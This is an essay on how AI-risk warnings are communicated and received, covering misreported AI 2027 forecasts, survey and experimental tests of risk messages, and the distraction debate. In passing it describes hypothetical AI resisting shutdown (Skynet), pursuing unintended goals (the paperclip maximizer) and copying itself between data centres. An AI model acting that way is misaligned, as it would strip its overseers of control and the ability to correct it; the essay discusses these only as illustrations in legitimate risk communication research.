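The authors kept publishing updates as their forecasts changed. The table gives their median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which they define as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
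|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecast had moved later. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", with superintelligence around 2034. A reader would conclude that a confident prediction had been wrong by about seven years, but Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by between two and three years.

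The AI Futures Project objected that *The Guardian* and others had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. The newspapers had also compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model run on median settings, which is a different kind of number, and had presented Lifland's settings as the view of Kokotajlo, who is better known. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that 2027 had never been a certainty, but it called the year a "central estimate", which it wasn't for any of the authors.

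So news of a correction spread, but in an inaccurate form. The accurate version seems to have spread much less. On the AI Futures Project's blog, the group's clarification drew 65 reactions, compared with 188 for the announcement of the new model that the newspapers were describing. Reactions are a poor measure of readership, and it is unknown how many of the millions who watched the videos have seen any update.

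The January headlines are also out of date. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the story's speed. At 75%, it would be mid-2027 before a leading company had AI that it valued more than all its human programmers. At 60%, it would be early 2028. Kokotajlo found that three other methods gave similar answers, while Halstead was more cautious, giving a 60% chance by January 2030. All of these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down, and people who repeat the forecasts may drop that caveat too.

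When 2027 ends, people who know only the title of AI 2027 will feel able to judge its prediction. If superhuman AI has not arrived, AI 2027 will be easy for opponents to mock. The authors could fairly reply that they had always thought a later date more likely, but they would have to reach many more people than read their clarification.

### What happened to the paperclip maximizer

A memorable detail can also displace the idea it was supposed to illustrate. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the overriding goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom's point was that an AI could be highly intelligent without having humane goals.

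Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the example at around the same time, has since said that in his version the programmers are trying to give the AI a goal other than making paperclips. They fail, and the AI ends up valuing tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips.

In the original paperclip argument, the AI may understand perfectly well what people want and not care, so better instructions don't help if engineers can't make the system adopt them. In the popular version, a factory owner carelessly tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it obeys too literally. Listeners naturally answer that the owner should have been more specific, or that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would realise nobody wants so many paperclips. Neither answer addresses the original argument.

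The popular version describes a real problem, because people do give AI systems badly specified goals. But it makes the problem sound easy to fix. A campaigner can find out which version a listener has picked up by asking whether better instructions would have prevented the disaster.

Bostrom chose an absurd goal as a placeholder, and *AI 2027* also had to specify what its AI wanted. It settled on one specific set of goals, and Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team gave that set a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A vaguer answer such as "something we did not intend" would have been far more likely to be true, but it would have made a duller story.

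### *The Terminator* and what people picture

In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military AI called Skynet attacks humanity after its operators panic and try to switch it off. This plot is fairly close to the argument that a system pursuing a goal may resist shutdown, but most people remember the metal skeletons with red eyes.

For "Scary Robots" (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about AI, and around a quarter described it as robots. In an American survey, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that people who had watched more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The British result doesn't show where people got the idea, since they see robots in news photographs and advertisements as well as in films. The American one is a correlation, and people who already distrust armed machines may enjoy those films more.

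Someone who has learned from films to expect an army of robots may conclude that there is no danger until one appears, and so ignore software that copies itself between data centres. But the films have also given people a way to imagine losing control of a machine. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* blames them for making the subject seem like fiction, but acknowledges that they help audiences understand catastrophic risks and convey their moral urgency. Chubb and colleagues add that eerie film music reinforces the idea of an uprising. Neither paper tested these effects. A later section describes how focus groups reacted when scripts mentioned science fiction.

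### How much stories persuade

Experiments on other topics show that stories change minds modestly. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) combined dozens of studies that measured whether people moved towards the position a story favoured after reading, hearing or watching it. The correlation between exposure and agreement was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. A correlation of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen person who has seen the story will hold the belief more strongly than a randomly chosen person who hasn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but only five studies had measured it.

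These figures don't show that a story works better than an argument. Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015) reviewed health messages and found that statistics affected beliefs and attitudes more, while stories affected what people intended to do more. If warnings about AI work similarly, a scenario may be better at getting a convinced person to act than at convincing a sceptic. *AI 2027* supplied both a story and statistics, so we can't tell from its success which one mattered.

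Scenarios may persuade people most when they picture themselves in them. In an experiment that Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982, some homeowners in Arizona heard about the benefits of cable television, while others had to imagine themselves enjoying it. When a company later offered subscriptions, about 20% of the first group and 47% of the second signed up. But the study was small, and people may be much less willing to imagine their own deaths than to imagine watching television.

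The persuasive power of stories also makes it hard to keep readers from forming false beliefs. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) told some people that a story was fiction and others that it was a factual report, and the story influenced both groups' beliefs about as much. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) found that readers picked up false facts from short stories even after a warning that the stories might contain errors. Calling a story about AI "only a scenario" probably won't stop people from treating its details as predictions.

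### Why forecasters still write them

*AI 2027* makes detailed predictions, which are more likely to be wrong than vague ones. Lifland, who co-wrote it, described this to AXRP as a trade-off, because specific statements give other people something to disagree with. He also pointed out that a story can contain too few surprises even if each step is the most likely one. Suppose some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out, yet the chance of at least one such event in 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Lifland suspected that the team had included too few surprises.

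Writing the story also exposed a weakness in the authors' hopes. They tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took more than a few months, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it needed governments to cooperate in ways they didn't believe would happen. The published good ending therefore depends on luck. Authors can recommend "international coordination" in a policy paper without discovering that they don't find it realistic.

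People can also check a detailed story against events. The August update found that *AI 2027* had been right to make automated coding the theme of early 2026, and roughly right about how far Chinese AI lagged behind American. It was less accurate about mid-2026, since China does not seem to have merged its AI projects and the leading American companies are less secure than the story supposed. Its least accurate forecast was about how important the public would consider AI. The survey Lifland and colleagues had chosen showed no progress, but they thought AI had plainly become more salient and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure.

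*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, written by someone involved in the project, defends AI 2027 as unusually good at being persuasive only if its claims are true. The published models and the grading support that defence for readers who look at them, but they are little help to someone who has only seen ten minutes of video. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios appeared, given the attention his own received.

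### Cheap ways to stay accurate

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while vague verbal uncertainty reduced it more. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. The figures covered topics such as unemployment and migration, which are less disputed than AI forecasts. Communicators often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop listening, but the result suggests that a campaigner would lose little trust by saying "probably between 2027 and 2035" instead of "2027".

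Stating confidence in words alone works poorly, because people disagree about what the words mean. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports. Readers' interpretations were closer to what the scientists meant when a phrase such as "very likely" came with a numerical range. Counts may be easier to understand than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because everyone in it also belongs to the first. Only 25% made this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, when asked how many of 100 men were in each group. "In about 20 of 100 futures like ours" might therefore protect listeners from the fallacy better than "20%", though we can't count futures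 the way we count patients.

Some evidence also supports offering several endings. *AI 2027* has two, partly because its team worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that people who had explained one possible outcome became less biased towards it after explaining another plausible one. But participants had to do the explaining themselves, and a viewer who leaves after the first ending gets no benefit from the second. An early sentence saying that the story could go either way would reach more people than a second ending.

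After journalists credited Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project changed its website to show Kokotajlo's numbers first. It also added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. The title, which every retelling repeats, was harder to change after publication. The group's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year in its title, but "Plan A" at least makes clear that it is a proposal.

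*AI 2027* might have reached fewer people with a less exact title, but there is no way to know how many fewer. Video platforms now let creators show different titles to different viewers. A campaign could run the same film as "AI 2027" and as "AI by 2030?", compare the clicks, and ask both audiences a month later what the film had predicted.

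## Which AI warnings persuade when tested

Several groups have shown AI warnings to members of the public and recorded the response. In one test, people compared messages on six themes, and extinction came last. Several other tests measured whether beliefs changed after a single message, and people who had read or watched something about extinction raised their estimate of the danger within minutes. These results are compatible, because a warning that comes last in a comparison can still change minds.

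### A contest between 18 messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and colleagues, aimed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

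This is a MaxDiff design, and it produces a lot of data from a modest sample. The respondents saw 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 messages in all, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times picked as strongest − times picked as weakest) ÷ times shown

Suppose people picked a message about jobs as the strongest 1,240 times and as the weakest 620 times (these counts are invented). Its score is (1,240 − 620) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.18. A message about extinction with the opposite counts would score about −0.18. If people had chosen at random, they would have picked each message as the strongest about 885 times and as the weakest about as often, for a score of about zero.

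Every question has one winning message and one losing message, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must add up to zero. A negative score therefore means a message did worse than its rivals, and doesn't show that it put anyone off.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as the weakest, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

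The order varied somewhat between groups. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most to messages about children and jobs. Those aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and Trump voters and the oldest respondents were the most receptive to warnings about weapons. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks last or second to last for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

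Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence could change its result. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message written as a tiny story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been zero. Wording could also have hurt existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the rhetorical technique, but they acknowledge that they could try only a few of the many possible messages. They also chose the messages, and they campaign for the approach that won.

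The result for weapons complicates their explanation. They argue that people push away reminders of death, yet the theme of weapons of mass destruction outscored both inequality and mental health. Respondents may have found familiar weapons more believable than a machine that escapes control, or they may have been reacting to the wars in the news.

Respondents said which message seemed most likely to move them, so the ranking relies on their predictions of their own behaviour. Nobody in the test signed a petition or contacted a representative. A campaign with room for only one theme in a leaflet can use the ranking to choose it, but the ranking can't show whether the leaflet would have any effect.

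### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test of whether arguments change beliefs. In 2024 the research group, best known for surveying AI researchers about the future of their field, polled about 570 members of the American public over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was and gave their estimate again.

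Ten of the arguments were real and one was a control. All eleven had the same introduction, which presented them as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but the control was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. For comparison, the average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

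Those percentages correspond to about 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The main round is therefore weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

The result looks even weaker next to the control, an argument about music. It was better at raising estimates than two of the real arguments, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Some of the changes in estimates must have come from something other than the arguments' content, such as inattention or the difficulty of giving the same number twice. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, and AI Impacts thinks this was because they couldn't easily find their earlier position again. One respondent rated an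 argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand: people's own values might lead to disaster if people gained far more power, AI could help people build catastrophic tools, and events might move too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as the comparison of AI to a second intelligent species, came next. But only about 45 people read each argument, and on average about nine raised their estimate and seven lowered it, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

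The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because campaigners use it constantly. A reader of the results offered a good explanation. The argument told people that experts give substantial credence to human extinction, "e.g. 5%". That is a high risk of extinction, but most respondents had probably just written down a higher one, since the median was 11%. Those who took the experts seriously therefore had a reason to lower their estimate. If that is what happened, the result is weak evidence about whether people trust experts.

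AI Impacts found its largest effect by accident, when it listed counterarguments alongside each argument in the first round. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen about once in 80 tries. That makes it stronger statistical evidence than the main result, despite the small sample. However, AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments or not.

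### News reports about extinction

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, tested real news items on 500 American and Dutch adults. Each participant saw one of ten articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after seeing it, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

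The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it higher, and between 26% and 64% did so, depending on the item. Videos worked better than articles.

These effects look far larger than those AI Impacts found, but there was no control group. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction know why the researchers are asking about extinction again, so naming AI may show only that they were paying attention. If a comparison group had watched a film about asteroids and then added asteroids to their lists just as readily, much of the apparent rise in awareness would have been due to the method.

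The Observatory's counting method was also biased towards finding an effect. It counted people who lowered their estimate as "no effect", along with those who didn't change it. Suppose 50 people read something that doesn't influence them, and by chance 14 give a higher estimate the second time, 14 a lower one and 22 the same one. By this method, the item would have raised the awareness of 28% of its readers. The rise in the average estimate is more reliable because increases and decreases cancel out.

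Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news* reports a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven items. The table shows some of the results.

| News item | More aware | Rise in average estimate of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 points |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points |
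| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points |

The Observatory suggested that items from trusted outlets were more effective. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. But the outlets published different items, so the effect of an outlet's reputation can't be separated from the effect of the item's content. Yudkowsky's article and one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy both appeared in *Time*, but the second raised the average estimate by only about 4 points.

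The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A reader of the Observatory's first report noted that Prolific's American users are mostly liberal and well educated, and such people tend to distrust Fox. In a more conservative sample, the Fox items might have done better than those from CNN. Researchers can avoid this problem by removing the names. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, showed American voters unattributed quotes about AI from prominent people in random order.

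Yudkowsky's article, an extremely blunt warning that called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, produced the largest rise in the average estimate. That doesn't support the idea that people recoil from plain talk about extinction. But the 7-point gap between the two *Time* articles could easily be luck. Suppose, as a guess, that individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 readers per article, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 4 points. The gap is less than twice that, so it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

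### The Harvard audience again

The survey that Kestin and Soares conducted at a Harvard talk in March 2026 shows how much the choice of audience matters. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93% already agreed with the 22-word extinction statement beforehand, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the talk, 96% agreed. So few had disagreed at the start that the talk had almost no room to persuade anyone on that question.

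Estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment had more room to change. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The less people said they had known about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimate: 60% of those who had heard a little did so, compared with 39% of those who had heard a moderate amount and 22% of those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

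Chance is an unlikely explanation for the shift among newcomers. Nine of them moved, all upwards, and nine coin tosses all come up heads only once in 512 tries on average. But they may have moved because they wanted to please the speaker or were caught up in a lively evening. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand. Someone impressed by the talk may have realised how little they used to know and rated themselves a beginner, which would exaggerate the link between inexperience and persuasion.

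The sample also excludes 40 people who answered only the first survey. Some of them may have left because they found the talk unconvincing. If so, the results from the remaining 89 would make it look more persuasive than it was.

### Three minutes of reading

Noah Wilson ran a pilot study with 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family. Each person read one of four short texts, taking about three minutes on average. One text reported experts' fears, one explained how AI systems can interpret goals too literally, one used an analogy to explain superintelligence, and one told a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

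Wilson asked people how the text had changed their views, rather than measuring those views before they read it. The question implies a change, and a friend of the researcher would probably want to report one. People also struggle to remember exactly how worried they were three minutes earlier.

The story about gradually losing control had the highest average score and the text on literal goals the lowest, but the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179 for concern and 0.400 for support for regulation). Wilson also reported an effect size, Cohen's f, of 0.228 for concern, and took it to mean that the texts had moderately increased concern. But f here measures how much the four texts differed from each other, and can be calculated from the F statistic of 1.67, the four groups and the 100 readers: √(1.67 × 3 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.228. If all four texts had left every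 reader equally alarmed, f would have been zero. The 79% result, despite its weaknesses, is therefore the pilot's only evidence that the texts persuaded readers.

The table compares the tests that measured a response to material about extinction or catastrophe from AI.

| Test | People | Comparison group | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 | None | Average estimate rose by 6.8 points |
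| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 | None | Average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item |
| AI Impacts, main round | 500 | Argument about music | Average estimate rose by about 1.3 points |
| Wilson | 100 | None | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | Average estimate rose by 6.4 points |

AI Impacts ran the only test with a control group, whose members read about music, and found the smallest effect. The control group doesn't explain the small effect, because AI Impacts did not subtract that group's change from its result. Differences in the material may explain more of the gap. Respondents in the AI Impacts poll read a brief argument from a stranger, while the Observatory's participants saw professional journalism and the Harvard audience spent about an hour with a practised speaker.

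### What people say when they reject the statement

None of these tests explains why some people remain unmoved. In 2023, researchers asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the 22-word statement, and asked those who disagreed why. About 31% disagreed, compared with 26% in an earlier survey, in which 59% had agreed.

The most common reason, which 36% of those people gave, was that other problems mattered more. About 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Around 9% thought people would always control AI, and a similar proportion mentioned its benefits. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, and two people objected that AI has no body. Campaigners who explain that AI isn't like *The Terminator* may be answering an objection that few people raise themselves.

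Respondents most often objected that other problems mattered more, partly because the statement places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks nuclear war is worse has a reason to disagree even if AI frightens them. Many respondents mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% compared with 28%). The reasons respondents gave may also be rationalisations, since people often don't know why they hold an opinion.

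People who think AI might cause extinction can still rank other problems above it, which helps to reconcile the message tests. The way researchers ask also changes how many people seem worried. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. When the pollster YouGov offered people a list of causes in 2023, 17% picked AI, even though they picked fewer causes overall. Rethink Priorities suggested that people might find the idea plausible only once someone mentions it, or might think of it but worry about looking silly. The second possibility fits Soares's complaint about embarrassment.

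### Randomised tests and pollsters' tests from 2026

The Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a larger trial in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, describes it as randomised and preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

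The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the top scorer. If so, extinction's 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, and we can't tell from the index how large the gap between the top and bottom was in practice. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but we don't know from the overall figure which harm led people to sign.

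The essay argues strongly for one side, and at least one of its other claims is questionable. It reports a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that polls, including Seismic's own, showed this concern holding steady at around 60%. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the essay's exact numbers for the Social Change Lab trial, though they may be accurate.

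Political campaign pollsters have found much less difference between concern about jobs and concern about superhuman AI when they ask about each separately. In surveys by Blue Rose Research (2026), Americans who expected AI to be bad for the number of jobs in the country outnumbered those who expected it to be good by 49 percentage points. When asked about AI becoming more intelligent than humans, 69% expected it to be mostly harmful to people and 17% mostly beneficial, a gap of 52 points. This doesn't contradict the MaxDiff ranking, because harm can be much milder than extinction. It does suggest that people can be about as pessimistic about one danger as another and still prefer that campaigners talk about only one of them.

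In the same surveys, the gap for the environment and climate change was only 16 points, much smaller than for jobs. Yet in the British trial, warnings about the environment did much better than warnings about jobs. The surveys and the trial differ in countries and questions, but if both results are right, the harm people most expect isn't necessarily the one that makes them most willing to act.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) to the prominence Blue Rose Research gave to the 69% figure. It called the question about superintelligence a science-fiction hypothetical and preferred another Blue Rose result, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. Both results can be true. Since 69% and 44% add up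 to 113%, at least 13% of people must belong to both groups, if the surveys represent the same public. These people may like the AI they use and still not want anyone to build AI smarter than humans.

ITIF has a stronger objection to an advertisement that Blue Rose tested. It says there is no credible basis for the script's claim that "AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years. Blue Rose measured how far the script moved voters towards Democratic candidates, but even a large shift would show only how well an exaggerated claim works. An accurate campaign would need to test a smaller number, which might persuade fewer voters. The shift also wouldn't show support for any AI policy, because a voter could switch parties without forming a view on one.

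Another experiment tested whether warnings about jobs change opinions on policy. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey of 2,440 American adults that gave some of them shorter timelines for automation than others. Those given shorter timelines became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but their support for government responses such as retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed. The researchers described people's beliefs about automation as "stubborn".

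This result limits what we can conclude from jobs doing well in the MaxDiff test. Respondents there picked jobs as a good reason to act, but people may pick a message because they already agree with it, in which case it would do little to change their views. However, the UC Merced experiment varied only the date, so a warning about a particular employer or profession might have a larger effect.

### Which differences hold up across methods

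Warnings about jobs beat warnings about extinction in both tests that compared people's readiness to act. The MaxDiff test gave Americans forced choices, while the British trial used random assignment, so the result probably isn't a quirk of either method. Much of the rest of the order is less certain because the tests covered different warnings. Environmental harm topped the British index but wasn't among the six MaxDiff themes. Children did very well in the MaxDiff test, but the British trial had only the broader category of relationships. A campaign therefore can't use either test to choose between warnings about children and warnings about data centres.

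In before-and-after tests, average estimates of the risk rose when people saw a case for extinction without a list of objections. This happened in both of the Observatory's rounds, at Harvard, and in AI Impacts' main round, so it is unlikely that most people ignored the message, at least on the day. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Increases ranged from about one point to 11, and none of these tests followed people up weeks later.

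People may also accept warnings about catastrophes caused by humans using AI more readily than warnings about those caused by AI with goals of its own. Weapons of mass destruction outscored existential risk in the MaxDiff test, and arguments about human processes came first in the AI Impacts poll. The evidence is thin, but two different methods gave consistent results.

Campaigners can sometimes combine themes. In the 2026 dial tests by Engagious, a script that moved from current problems to future catastrophe appealed to both conservatives and liberals. The MaxDiff test could not have detected this because it did not test messages in combination.

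The test results differ most on what happens when people hear counterarguments. In AI Impacts' first round, a few printed counterarguments were enough that most people who changed their estimate lowered it. At Harvard, Kestin raised counterarguments for much of the evening and estimates still rose. The Harvard audience was friendlier, but Soares was also there to answer each point, while the AI Impacts respondents saw the objections with no reply. A reader of the AI Impacts results suggested adding a response beneath each counterargument. Outside a survey, people will hear objections to an AI warning whether or not the campaigner mentions them, so a test that includes both objections and replies would be more realistic than most of those above.

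## Do extinction warnings and present harms compete or help each other?

Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Sarah Myers West think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Campaigners who start by talking about chatbots and layoffs hope that anger about present harms will make people readier to worry about catastrophe. Researchers have tested the critics' claim on 10,800 people, but the evidence for the campaigners' hope is much thinner and comes mostly from focus groups.

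### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments from the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between the groups would come from the subject and not the writing.

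Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

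The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such threats, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the estimated effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms.

| What participants rated about present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
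| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that a difference this large would be unusual if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered, which was 69. Without it, an average of three or four of those tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

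Only one of the seven results passes the threshold after the adjustment, and it is an increase. The result that looks most like distraction, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, just misses it. But Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question again in the third experiment, with a larger sample, and found a slight rise.

The third experiment, the largest of the three, found no fall in either rating, but it could have missed a small one. An estimate of 0.11 with an unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.40. The same calculation for likelihood gives an interval from about −0.18 to 0.32. The headlines in this experiment therefore probably did not lower either rating by more than a fifth of a point out of ten.

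In the third experiment, the headlines about existential threats did not reliably change participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats either (an increase of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value of 0.25). If five headlines barely make people more worried about extinction, it isn't surprising that they don't reduce other worries. A frightening film might have a larger effect on both.

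The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a stronger conclusion from the results than Hoes and Gilardi do. It argues that reading about existential risk "seems to clearly increase" concern about immediate risks, which makes sense if people who learn one alarming thing about a technology become warier of it in general. Six of the seven estimates in the table are increases, which fits that explanation. But "clearly" overstates the evidence, because several of the estimates come from the same people answering similar questions, and only the first is strong enough to rely on.

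The essay has a better objection to the claim in the paper's abstract that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, which is reasonable, since present harms are already happening, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. People can think a risk is less likely without being less concerned about it.

### What ratings miss about attention

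A participant who rates one harm 9 out of 10 can give the next harm the same rating, but attention in politics is more limited. Suppose a minister is equally worried about chatbots that harm teenagers and systems that escape control, but has time for only one bill before the next election. The minister's ratings would show no distraction even if a month of extinction headlines had determined which bill went ahead. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank harms and measured support for a petition, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the three ratings.

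The experiments are also a poor guide to the effect of years of coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Over several years, editors decide which reporters to hire, charities decide what to fund, and readers get bored. Any of these could draw attention away from present harms in ways a single sitting would not reveal, or could lead people who first read about extinction to look into AI's other problems.

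Hoes's wording was more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich announcement of the study, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of alertness to present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the study as evidence against the idea that such discussion distracts individuals from present harms, but says it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the study with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

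The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out, and he responded to it by saying he had been wrong. The study measured individual opinions, but Narayanan thought the fear of distraction had not come true for the coalitions that lobby over policy either. He gave President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as an example. In his view, the groups worried about catastrophe and those worried about present harms had each benefited from the other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

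The order fits his account, since it came five months after the 22-word statement on extinction and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so this one may be weak evidence of how the spring's headlines affected funding.

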